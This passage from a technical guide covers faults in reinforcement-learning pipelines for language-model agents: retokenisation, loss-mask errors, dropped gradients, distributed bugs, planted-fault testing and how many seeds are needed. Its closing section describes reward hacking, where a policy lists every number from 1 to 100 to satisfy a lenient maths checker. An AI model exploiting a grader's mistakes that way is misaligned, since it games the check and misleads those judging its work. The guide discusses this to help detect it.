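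He and colleagues therefore start a new training sample whenever the next prompt doesn't begin with the exact tokens of the previous prompt and reply. The turns before the break can still be trained on, in their own sample. In the researchers' coding-agent runs, only 36% of rollouts stayed in a single sample, and the average rollout produced 2.4. The breaks had several causes, including summaries and retokenisation, so these figures don't measure how often retokenisation occurs.

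Splitting a conversation into several samples requires more computation because each new sample repeats the earlier context. If every turn adds the same number of tokens and the conversation is split at every turn boundary, n turns require (n + 1)/2 times as much processing as they would in one sequence. That is 3 times as much for the five turns in Prime Intellect's example, and about 20 times as much for 40 turns.

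Templates that drop earlier reasoning break almost every boundary, so this extra computation matters most for reasoning models. jybsuper, in *Efficient Forward Pass for Agent RL*, tested two ways to avoid it on a three-turn conversation. The first reuses the stored intermediate results for the shared context. The second includes each reply twice, with and without its reasoning, and an attention mask controls which copy later tokens can read. The first method gave the same most likely token as separate passes at 99.1% of positions, and the second did so at 98.2%. jybsuper attributes the differences to different GPU kernels. Miles instead changes the template to keep the reasoning. This is simpler, but the finished agent should then run with the changed template too, or it will receive contexts that never appeared in training.

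Splitting can also distort the advantages. Suppose a successful rollout splits into three samples and a failed one stays whole. If the group baseline counts rollouts, the advantages are 1 and −1. If it counts samples, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives advantages of 0.577 for each successful sample and −1.732 for the failed one. How the text happened to be tokenised would then change how strongly the update penalises failure. He et al. recommend computing the baseline over rollouts, averaging the loss within each rollout first, and keeping all of a rollout's samples in the same update.

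The experiment gives only modest support for counting rollouts, and the arithmetic is the stronger argument. The validation score was 35.0% with a baseline over samples, 33.1% with a baseline over rollouts, and 38.2% with a baseline over rollouts and the loss also averaged by rollout. If these scores come from the roughly 400 test tasks, each has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

### Checks for a multi-turn pipeline

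Single-turn tests usually miss these faults because they contain no tool call to rewrite and no earlier reasoning to drop. The one-token gradient test passes because a single-token answer normally re-encodes to the same token. The direction check passes if the saved batch already contains the re-encoded tokens. Even re-encoding many real answers may not reveal the faults. Dong and Qin found no changes in 2,048 Qwen3-8B answers to addition problems.

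The tester should therefore trigger the fault with a scripted conversation. In place of the engine's output, the script supplies token IDs that include a word split into two tokens, a compact JSON tool call containing `false`, and some reasoning before the call. It then supplies a second reply after the tool result. The tester should run the script twice, returning the result once as a tool message and once as a user message, because templates treat them differently.

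The most important check is that token IDs match exactly, with no tolerance because they are integers. For every model call, the tester logs the prompt IDs that the engine read and the reply IDs that it sampled. In the training sample, the tokens in the loss must match the reply IDs, and everything before each reply must match that call's prompt IDs. The second comparison catches tokens that software later inserted in place of what the engine read.

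A prefix test at every turn helps to find the cause by checking that the next prompt begins with the same tokens as the previous prompt and reply. If it doesn't, the tester decodes both versions. If the text is the same, the cause is retokenisation; otherwise, the template, the tool parser or the harness changed the text. Deliberate rewrites should be logged separately so that unexplained breaks are easy to spot.

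Comparing the finished buffer with a fresh render of the whole conversation tests whether the buffer follows the model's normal format. The two shouldn't have to match exactly, because the buffer is supposed to keep "Hel" and "lo". Miles compares the sequence of message markers and the text between them, and allows differences only in the model's own replies. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a similar comparison with an option to ignore whitespace, but that option would also ignore a missing line break.

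Comparing the trainer's log-probabilities with the engine's recorded ones turn by turn can reveal a changed context that the ID logs missed. The gaps in the fifth turn should be similar to those in the first. A jump right after a tool result suggests that the trainer and the engine were given different conversations. An average over all tokens, such as NVIDIA's measure, can easily hide such a jump. *Miles v0.1* recommends repeating the token checks with a live model on a GPU, because a template that passes on its own can still fail with real stop tokens and a real tool parser.

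## How do loss-mask errors train a model on the wrong text?

An agent's rollout puts the policy's text and text from other sources in one token sequence. Even when every token ID is correct, the trainer needs a loss mask to identify the tokens the policy wrote. The mask is one for tokens the policy sampled, including its tool calls and the marker that ends each turn, and zero for prompts, user turns, tool results such as terminal output, retrieved passages, template markers and padding.

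This rule follows from the policy gradient. The probability of a rollout τ is a product over its tokens y. The policy supplies the factors for the sampled positions S, and the environment supplies the factors for the inserted positions E:

$$\nabla_\theta\log P(\tau)=\sum_{t\in S}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})+\sum_{t\in E}\nabla_\theta\log P_{\text{env}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Given the text so far, a search engine's results don't depend on the model's weights, so the second sum is zero. Without a mask, the trainer replaces that sum with the gradient of the probability that the policy would have written those results itself.

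### What a final reward does to each token

Most agents get one reward at the end of the rollout. *MTSQL-R1* (2025), which trains a model to query databases over several turns, follows the standard GRPO rule that all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, and masks query results and human instructions out of the loss. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object to the shared advantage in *Turn-PPO* because some turns contribute more to the outcome than others.

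If a tool result is left unmasked, its tokens get the same advantage as the tokens the policy wrote. The update then makes the policy more likely to write that result itself after a success and less likely after a failure, even if the tool was right and the policy misread it.

The effect of adding a constant to the advantage cancels on average for sampled tokens, but not for tool output, which *VerlTool* (2025) describes as off-policy. Tool tokens can also produce large gradients when the policy gives them low probability. The gradient on a tool token's logit is 0.99 times its token weight if the token has a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.1 times for a sampled token with a probability of 0.9. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the gradient norm when unmasked environment text is unexpected.

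Even with a correct loss mask, tool tokens can cause a problem in PPO, which passes the final reward backward from token to token. With a decay of 0.95 per token, a 500-token tool result would shrink the credit reaching earlier turns by a factor of more than 100 billion. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by skipping tool tokens when it passes the reward back.

### One conversation, three masks

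Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and the policy calls a calculator and reports the result. The rollout has an advantage of 1, and the loss divides by the number of trained tokens. Each row of the table is one token, and the last three columns give its weight before averaging over the group.

| Token | Source | Correct mask | Shifted by one | Tool result included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24? | User | 0 | 0 | 0 |
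| Assistant marker | Template | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| calculate | Policy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 17 × 24 | Policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| End of turn | Policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Tool marker | Template | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 408 | Tool | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Assistant marker | Template | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 408 | Policy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.167 |
| End of turn | Policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Padding | Trainer | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

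A positive weight pushes the token's probability up, and an advantage of −1 would push the same tokens down.

The shifted mask has the same off-by-one error that can affect a single answer, but it repeats the error in every turn, omitting the first token and including the token after the end. In this example, the final "408" gets no credit. The first token can also decide whether the agent calls a tool or answers, so the shift can remove the reward from that decision. A shift in the other direction trains the model on the assistant marker and omits the end marker.

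Including the one-token tool result in the loss takes a sixth of the total weight away from the policy's own text. Real tool results are much longer. If a rollout has 100 sampled tokens and 500 retrieved ones, five sixths of the weight goes to text that the policy didn't write.

### Training without the mask

In the best-known comparison, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It ran PPO for 500 steps with and without a mask on the retrieved text, then measured exact-match accuracy on seven question-answering datasets. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it.

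The smaller model did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven datasets, although Jin and colleagues describe the mask's benefit as consistent. They report one score per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the smaller model's masked and unmasked scores is noise. The unmasked 7-billion-parameter model beat the best baseline without search training, which scored 30.4%. A team with this bug and no masked run for comparison would probably have thought its pipeline worked.

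*Tool-Star* (2025) reports a worse outcome from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to use both search and Python. Without the mask, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper says this collapse did not occur in an earlier study with a single tool, and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. The algorithm may also matter, since Jin and colleagues used PPO for their mask comparison and found that GRPO could collapse even with the mask.

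But learning to predict tool output isn't always harmful. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed the mask during supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 terminal sessions, in which about 45% of the tokens were terminal output. They then ran ordinary GRPO, which applies no loss to that output. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

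| Model and number of attempts | Output masked in fine-tuning | Output included |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, one attempt | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, 16 attempts | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, one attempt | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 attempts | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Verma warns that supervised training on tool output teaches a model to invent results instead of calling the tool. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' scores, this warning seems too strong as a general rule, although they measured task success rather than invented results.

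*ECHO* (2026) trains on terminal output during RL, but through a separate prediction loss that isn't multiplied by the advantage. A failed rollout therefore still teaches the model to predict what the terminal printed. With a mask bug, a failed rollout instead makes that output less likely.

### Masking too much

Leaving sampled tokens out of the loss is also an error. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) shows that doing so changes what training optimises unless the gradients of the omitted tokens are uncorrelated with the advantage. Tool calls rarely meet that condition, because they affect whether the rollout succeeds.

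*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) tested two such masks in a related kind of training, where a teacher model gives feedback on the student's own tokens. One mask excluded only the markers around each tool call from the loss, and the other excluded the whole call. After 20 updates, 29% of 15,441 calls contained invalid JSON with the first mask, compared with 0.3% of 11,905 with the second.

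The second mask located calls by counting opening and closing tags. If the model opened a call and never closed it, the mask could continue into later turns and remove them too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) records each message's role instead of searching the text, and uses the resulting mask for both the reward loss and the KL penalty.

Role labels also help with text that only looks like the policy's. When the Search-R1 agent takes an invalid action, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This text is in the first person, but the policy didn't sample it. If the mask removed only the passages between retrieval tags, the policy would still be trained on it.

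### End markers, padding and cut-off answers

Code written for single-turn training often finds the first end token and sets the mask to zero after it. In a conversation, this removes every assistant turn except the first from the loss. If there is no end token, the code may treat the entire row as the answer, including the padding. This seldom matters in single-turn training, because an answer without an end token has usually reached the length limit, leaving little or no padding. But an agent can run out of time partway through a short turn, leaving a lot of padding after it.

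Many setups also use the end token for padding, so a mask that removes every token with the padding ID from the loss also removes the real end tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then never learns to stop. In RL, the policy may already be able to stop, but the reward no longer directly trains it on when to do so.

The opposite mistake is to add an end token that the policy didn't sample. jybsuper, who rewrote verl's multi-turn masking, explains in *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization* that single-turn training appends an end token so that the model learns when to stop. If a rollout hit the length limit, appending an end token and setting that token's mask to one would credit or blame the policy for stopping when it had been cut off.

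Hugging Face recommends leaving a cut-off rollout unchanged and training on its sampled tokens. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead masks the whole rollout if it exceeds the length or turn limit or has no final answer. This is meant to stabilise training, but it also removes any penalty for exceeding the limits. Masking also affects the rest of the group. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the last rollout was cut off, masking it after computing the advantages leaves 1.732, −0.577 and −0.577, which no longer add up to zero. Recomputing the advantages without that rollout gives 1.414, −0.707 and −0.707.

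### Wrong denominators

Even with a correct mask, token weights can be wrong if the loss divides by the wrong count. Search-R1 and MTSQL-R1 both divide by the number of unmasked tokens. If the code divides by the full length instead, each sampled token in a rollout with 100 sampled tokens and 400 tool tokens gets a fifth of its intended weight. Rollouts with more tool output then get less weight, whether or not they succeed.

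Verma describes another case in TRL, which occurs when the trainer uses a single importance ratio for the whole answer. The loss has one value per answer, but two of the averaging options multiply it by a mask with one value per token. PyTorch silently copies the single value across the row, so the sum multiplies each advantage by the answer's token count. An answer of 200 tokens counts four times as much as one of 50 with the same advantage. Verma recommends the averaging option named `grpo`, which avoids this.

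### Encoding only the new message

One way to build a loss mask from a list of messages is to use the chat template to identify the assistant's tokens. This works only if the template contains generation markers, and jybsuper found that very few templates did.

verl therefore compares successive versions of the conversation. It renders the text before and after adding a message, cuts off the part that was already there, and encodes only the remainder. If the new message comes from the assistant, the mask gets a one for each new token. For assistant messages, the earlier version already includes the assistant marker, so that marker stays out of the loss.

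The method assumes that adding a message leaves the earlier text unchanged. In one of jybsuper's examples, the model QwQ-32B answers a sum with about 55 characters of reasoning, and the user replies "Thank you!" Adding the reply makes the template delete the reasoning. The reply and its markers total only about 38 characters, so the new text is shorter than the old. The method keeps only the text past the old length, so the user's message disappears from the training sequence. A longer message would lose only its beginning.

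verl's solution is to render each new message after the same short dummy conversation, which contains one system message and one user message. Since there is no earlier reasoning to delete, the cut stays in the right place. This still relies on templates not changing system or user messages. verl's comparison with a full encoding, mentioned in the previous section, is meant to catch templates that do, as well as pieces that encode differently on their own.

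A mask can include too much text even when the cut is correct. The method counts the line break after Qwen's end marker as part of the assistant's message, so the loss includes a token that the policy didn't sample.

The sample code in verl's documentation has a more obvious problem if `token_ids` holds the entire conversation. After adding each message, the code extends the mask by the full length of `token_ids`. Messages of 3 and 2 tokens would produce 3 + 5 = 8 mask entries for 5 tokens. jybsuper's version uses the length of the new message, so the documentation may contain a shortened example.

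### A mask of zeros

While preparing supervised fine-tuning for a web agent, Verma found that Qwen3.5's chat template lacks the generation markers TRL needs to train only on assistant text. Depending on the version, TRL either stops with an error or returns a mask of all zeros, in which case the model learns nothing.

Verma reports that the loss curve can look plausible even when the mask selects no tokens. This is surprising, because an average over no tokens should be zero or undefined. A falling loss would suggest that the trainer was using other tokens, perhaps all of them. Verma fixes this by adding the markers around assistant text in the template and stopping the run if the mask's total is zero.

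### Checking the mask

Verma recommends decoding one conversation and reading the text where the mask is one. This catches most faults in building the mask, but it can miss a shift introduced later, inside the loss. A tester can instead measure which tokens the loss reinforces. With the KL penalty off and a positive advantage, the loss pushes up only one logit at each position it trains, the logit of the token being trained, as in the one-token gradient test. The tester can decode and print these tokens to see the trained text without relying on the trainer's own alignment. In the calculator example, if the mask were shifted, the printed text would include the tool marker and omit "calculate".

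Another useful check is to compare the mask's total with the number of tokens the engine sampled, including end tokens. The framework described in swift's *Multi-turn Training* lets each turn return its token IDs and mask, so this check can run on each turn. In the example, the correct total is 5. Including the tool result gives 6, and leaving out both end markers gives 3. The shifted mask also gives 5, so this check can't replace printing the text.

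Changing one rollout's reward tests the mask and the reward together. The tester should first switch off the group baseline, because otherwise the change alters the whole group's advantages. If the example's reward rises from 1 to 2, the weight of each of its five sampled tokens should rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and every other weight in the batch should stay the same. A tool token whose weight changes was wrongly given a 1 in the mask, and a sampled token whose weight stays the same was wrongly given a 0.

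Changing the tool's text can change the gradient even when the loss mask is correct, because the mask removes tool tokens only as targets and the policy still takes them as input. Suppose the policy gives its final "408" a probability of 0.98 after the calculator returns 408, but only 0.10 after it returns 407. With a token weight of 0.2 in both cases, the push on that token's logit rises from 0.004 to 0.18. The gradient also passes back through attention to the embeddings of the tool's tokens, so a nonzero gradient there doesn't mean the mask is wrong.

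An exact test is possible when a rollout ends with a tool result, for instance because the agent reached its turn limit. No sampled token comes after that result, so the loss shouldn't depend on it. The tester can replace all the inserted tokens after the last sampled one, keeping the length and reward the same, and recompute the gradient with deterministic GPU kernels. The new gradient should match the original bit for bit. If it doesn't, the loss includes text that the policy didn't write.

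## Which faults pass all of these checks?

Each check covers only part of the path from reward to weights. The table shows which checks from earlier sections catch each common fault. The entries apply when the tester runs each check in its most informative form, for instance with the engine's own log-probabilities at step zero. "Maybe" means the result depends on the size of the fault or the settings.

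| Fault | Step zero | Constant reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | Small task | Direction of update | Rebuilt token weights | Token and mask checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in the trainer | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rewards on the wrong answers | no | maybe | maybe | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| New weights never reach the engine | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
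| Tool output in the loss | no | no | no | no | maybe | maybe | maybe | yes |
| Re-encoded tokens | maybe | no | no | no | maybe | maybe | maybe | yes |
| KL penalty with the wrong sign | no | yes | no | maybe | maybe | no | no | no |
| Engine and trainer disagree | yes | maybe | no | no | maybe | maybe | no | no |
| All token weights ten times too large | no | no | no | no | maybe | maybe | yes | no |
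| Lost micro-batch gradients | no | no | no | no | maybe | maybe | no | no |
| Badly chosen reward | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Faults that only weaken the update are much harder to catch than a reversed sign, which several checks catch because it trains the policy to lower its reward. For example, no check in the table is certain to catch lost micro-batch gradients, and DeepSpeed had this fault for more than a year.

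### The gradients that DeepSpeed dropped

When DeepSpeed offloaded the optimiser's data to CPU memory, it used only the first micro-batch's gradient. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* traces the fault to a copy command inside a branch that ran only for that micro-batch. The fault affected any framework that combined this offloading with stage 1 or 2 of ZeRO, DeepSpeed's method of dividing the data structures used in training among GPUs. TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory support that combination.

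DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a 2024 code change, introduced the bug while correcting other errors in the same routine. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the 2026 correction, someone had pointed out the problem in a comment on the earlier change.

The researchers exposed the bug by running the same supervised fine-tuning in OpenRLHF and in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. OpenRLHF's gradient norm was far too low with offloading, but matched verl's when they patched the copy command or kept the optimiser on the GPU. They also found that OpenRLHF averaged the loss separately within each micro-batch, the same fault that Verma lists for TRL. The scores below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over six benchmarks and three seeds.

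| Version | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

A model that scores 48.3 doesn't look broken, and several research groups had used such weakened models as baselines for new methods that mix supervised training with RL. With both bugs fixed, ordinary supervised training followed by RL beat the best of those methods by 3.8 points on mathematics.

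The mechanism carries over to RL trainers, which share the optimiser code. In the one-parameter example with one answer per micro-batch, the push on z falls from 0.433 to 0.325 when the right answer comes first, and to 0.036 when a wrong one does. The average over random orders is a quarter of the correct push. Adam largely undoes a constant shrinkage, but the policy still learns from a quarter of the data, so its updates are about twice as noisy. Sorting rollouts by length would make this worse, because the policy would always learn from the same end of the length range.

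The size of the loss may not be the same in RL. The researchers ran their own RL in verl, so they didn't measure what dropped gradients do to an RL run. But they found that RL started at a lower reward and ended with a lower score when it began from the badly fine-tuned model.

### What a second implementation can show

Two frameworks can disagree without either having a bug, because their defaults differ. The inference engine can also cause a difference. *Rollout Cards* (2026) cites a report of reward curves that diverged between two versions of vLLM on the same seed. A tester therefore has to match the averaging rule, clipping limits and other settings before treating a difference as evidence of a bug.

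Comparing implementations can also miss a bug that they share. LLaMA-Factory and early versions of verl had the same averaging bug as OpenRLHF, so a comparison among those three would not have revealed it. The researchers suggest that the bug came from pretraining code, where the averaging makes no difference because every micro-batch has the same number of tokens.

A simpler comparison needs only one framework. The tester processes a saved batch as one micro-batch, then as four, and compares the gradients that reach the optimiser. They should match apart from rounding, provided the loss divides by the same total both times. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes a similar test for a related bug, comparing a three-layer network with and without offloading. Some weights differed by 0.002, twice the learning rate, before the fix. The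 largest difference afterwards was less than 10⁻⁸.

### Faults that appear only at scale

A test on one GPU can't reveal an error in how GPUs combine their results. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes a trainer that averaged gradients across GPUs before adding the last micro-batch. With N GPUs and K micro-batches per step, the size of the error relative to the step's gradient is

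$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac1K$$

With four micro-batches, this is zero on one GPU, 12.5% on two and 22% on eight.

The first update can also differ from all the later ones. Before the 2024 repair, DeepSpeed's micro-batch counter ran 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first update and 0, 1, 2, 3 in every later update, so a check at step zero would have tested a case that never occurred again. Other code runs only when an answer exceeds a certain length or when training resumes from a checkpoint. The tester should therefore repeat the gradient checks with the full number of GPUs, the longest rollouts and a checkpoint from late in a run.

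*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 resolved bugs in three such frameworks. Nearly every type of cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so a symptom does little to narrow down the cause. Reproducing a bug often took substantial resources, but 48% of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer.

### Comparing every layer with a trusted run

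*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for faults in distributed training. It compares a run on several GPUs with a trusted single-GPU version of the same model, using identical weights and data.

1. Run the trusted version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, about as large as one rounding error. The differences show how much rounding alone can alter each layer's output and gradient.
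2. Run the distributed version for one training step and reassemble the pieces that each GPU holds.
3. For each result A in the trusted run and its counterpart B, compute the relative error ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖. Flag it if it is well above the level from the first step.
4. To find the source, give every layer the correct input in both versions, so that an error in one layer can't spread to the next.

The thresholds work because rounding errors grow slowly from layer to layer. The two bugs that Jiang and colleagues plot caused errors around 100 times the precision of the number format, while rounding errors stayed close to that precision.

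TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs reproduced from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for training large models. These included wrongly scaled losses, unsynchronised weights and a parameter update that never happened. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. All three produced wrong gradients. Two involved context parallelism, which divides one long text among several GPUs, so short texts on a single GPU would never have triggered them.

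One known bug selected the wrong word embeddings when several GPUs shared a layer. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, while the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from the correct run.

The trusted version has to fit on one device, so a team with a very large model must test a smaller one. TTrace also checks only the trainer, and only in the configuration being tested. Feeding it a saved batch of rollouts with fixed advantages would extend the comparison to the RL loss, but not to the engine or the grader.

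### Planting faults to test the checks

A check that has never raised an alarm may be unable to detect faults. To find out, the tester can plant one known fault in a copy of the pipeline and see which checks detect it. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Good faults to start with are negating the advantages, moving each reward to the next answer, and including tool output in the loss. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) base their planted faults on real RL bugs from public code, which makes the results more relevant.

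The tester should set the alarm threshold before running the checks. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that changing the definition of "detected" can change which faults count as caught.

In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) planted up to 25 faults in PPO runs on four simulated control tasks. They replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros, old values or values from another environment, and varied how many values were wrong. When at most 10% were wrong, a threshold on the learning curve caught no more than one run in ten. Comparing final returns with those of ten fault-free seeds caught at most 21% of runs unless every value was wrong. When every reward was replaced with zero, the log showed the best possible score on two tasks, although the policies were very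 poor.

Most of the missed faults did little harm to the policy. Of the 728 runs that passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free seeds in a clean evaluation. However, the tasks were easy and gave frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu warn that the result may not hold for sparse rewards or long tasks.

They also recorded each step on both sides of the connection and compared the records. The comparison caught every fault in the exchanged data across the 585 faulty runs where they used it, and it added a median of 3% to training time on one task. The perfect score is less impressive because they defined these faults as differences between the two sides. The equivalent check for a language model is to compare the engine's token IDs with the trainer's.

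*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) reports a similar test on supervised models, with 17 types of planted bug in 103 models. An alarm counted as a detection only if it did not also occur on the healthy version of the same model. Training on a single batch until the loss fell, the supervised counterpart of a small task, caught 24% of the bugs. A monitor of losses and gradients caught 43%, but it also raised an alarm on 23% of the healthy models. Gwardys's own set of 18 checks caught 78%. However, only 3 of 28 real bugs from Stack Overflow were of a kind that those checks could detect, so a high score on planted bugs is weak evidence that the checks would catch other kinds.

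### How many runs does a small fault take?

If a fault only lowers the final score, the tester has to distinguish the drop from ordinary variation between seeds. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n\approx16\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the formula with 8 in place of 16 for paired runs that share a seed, where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. With independent runs, the variance of a difference is twice that of a single run, so 8 becomes 16.

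| Drop in score | s = 0.45 points | s = 1 point | s = 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 4 | 196 |
| 1 point | 4 | 16 | 784 |
| 0.5 points | 13 | 64 | 3,136 |

All three spreads are realistic. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports about 0.45 points for GRPO averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports 0.8 to 1.0 for an 8-billion-parameter agent. Both figures come from only three runs. The 9.9-point spread that Dong and Qin found between runs with differently ordered data corresponds to about 7 points per run.

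The formula is too optimistic when it gives very small numbers, and variation between runs can't be estimated from a single run, so three runs per version is a sensible minimum. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also warn that such calculations can be inaccurate when results violate the test's assumptions, as they would if an occasional run collapsed.

The DeepSpeed optimiser bug caused a 5.1-point drop, which was easy to see with three seeds. The averaging bug caused a drop of only 0.8 points, and detecting it would take about 18 runs per version while the optimiser bug was still there. With the optimiser fixed, results varied less between runs and about five per version would be enough, so it helps to fix the largest fault first.

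Sharing seeds can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in three pairs of runs with the smaller model. The standard deviation of these gains is 0.17 points. It would have been about 0.76 if the runs in each pair had been independent. The evaluation also needs enough questions. Verma saw the ranking of models change when a 36-question evaluation grew to 500 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500.

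Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two versions are equal, because the test may have had too few runs. The tester should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then check that the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that margin. For the repaired OpenRLHF and verl, the interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.6 points, which fits within a margin of one point but not half a point.

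### A faithful update on the wrong reward

Suppose a maths checker gives a reward of 1 to any answer that contains the right number. A policy that lists every number from 1 to 100 will often earn that reward. The tokens in those answers should then get positive advantages, and a correct trainer makes them more likely. The logs match, the mask is right and the probabilities move in the direction set by the advantages, so these checks pass even though the reward is faulty.

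*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic bugs in programs that score mathematics, tool calls and code. Simple search and RL-style optimisation could reliably find wrong answers that these programs rewarded. The paper recommends attacking the reward function with unusual inputs before training and comparing its scores with those of a stricter version. These checks are just as necessary after the rest of the pipeline is repaired, because the model will learn to exploit the reward function's mistakes faster when training works better.
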